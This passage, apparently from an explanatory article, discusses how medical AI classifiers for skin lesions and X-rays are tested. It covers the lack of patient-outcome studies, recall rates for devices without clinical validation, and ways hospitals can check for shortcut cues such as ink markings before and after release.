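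Studies of patient outcomes are even rarer. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, the great majority of cleared devices have no linked prospective study of outcomes that matter to patients. Without such studies, it is hard to tell which of a device's errors harmed patients and which ones a doctor corrected.

The lack of documented failures is stronger evidence against frequent, obvious failures than against rare, subtle ones. If a widely sold classifier flagged every mole, many doctors would notice and some would complain. A shortcut that causes a few extra errors in a small group could continue for years without anyone tracing the errors to it.

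### Checks before and after release

The most direct way to learn how a classifier will perform at a hospital is to test it there before anyone acts on its answers. The Australian study is a good model because its researchers compared the classifier's scores with laboratory results without letting the scores affect treatment. A hospital would also have to follow up a random sample of the cases that both the doctor and the classifier considered harmless, or it would miss their shared mistakes. Such a test can be slow. The two Australian clinics recruited patients for about three years and found 114 melanomas.

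Devices without clinical testing seem to be recalled more often. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for the type of company and some other differences. In Ren and colleagues' data, companies recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Testing may catch faults before release, but careful manufacturers may also be more likely to test, so these comparisons do not show how many recalls testing would prevent.

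A site test averages over whatever images arrive, so developers should also alter the cues they suspect. Winkler and colleagues found a large effect of ink using only 130 lesions. A hospital could photograph moles before and after marking them, or add the scale bars that its cameras print. For X-rays, it could swap left–right markers or erase drains from the images, though none of these tests would reveal a cue that nobody suspects.

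After release, the hospital can record whether the suspected cue was present in each image, along with the classifier's answer and the eventual diagnosis. It should also record the camera and software version, since an update can change the images or the classifier. If ink raised the false alarm rate from 16% to 54%, as in Winkler and colleagues' test, 50 benign moles with ink and 50 without would be enough to show the difference clearly. Reliably detecting a rise from 16% to 21% would take more than 900 in each group.

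A difference between the marked and unmarked groups would not prove that the ink was responsible, because doctors tend to mark moles that already look suspicious. To test the ink's effect, the hospital would have to photograph some of those moles before and after marking them and compare the classifier's outputs.
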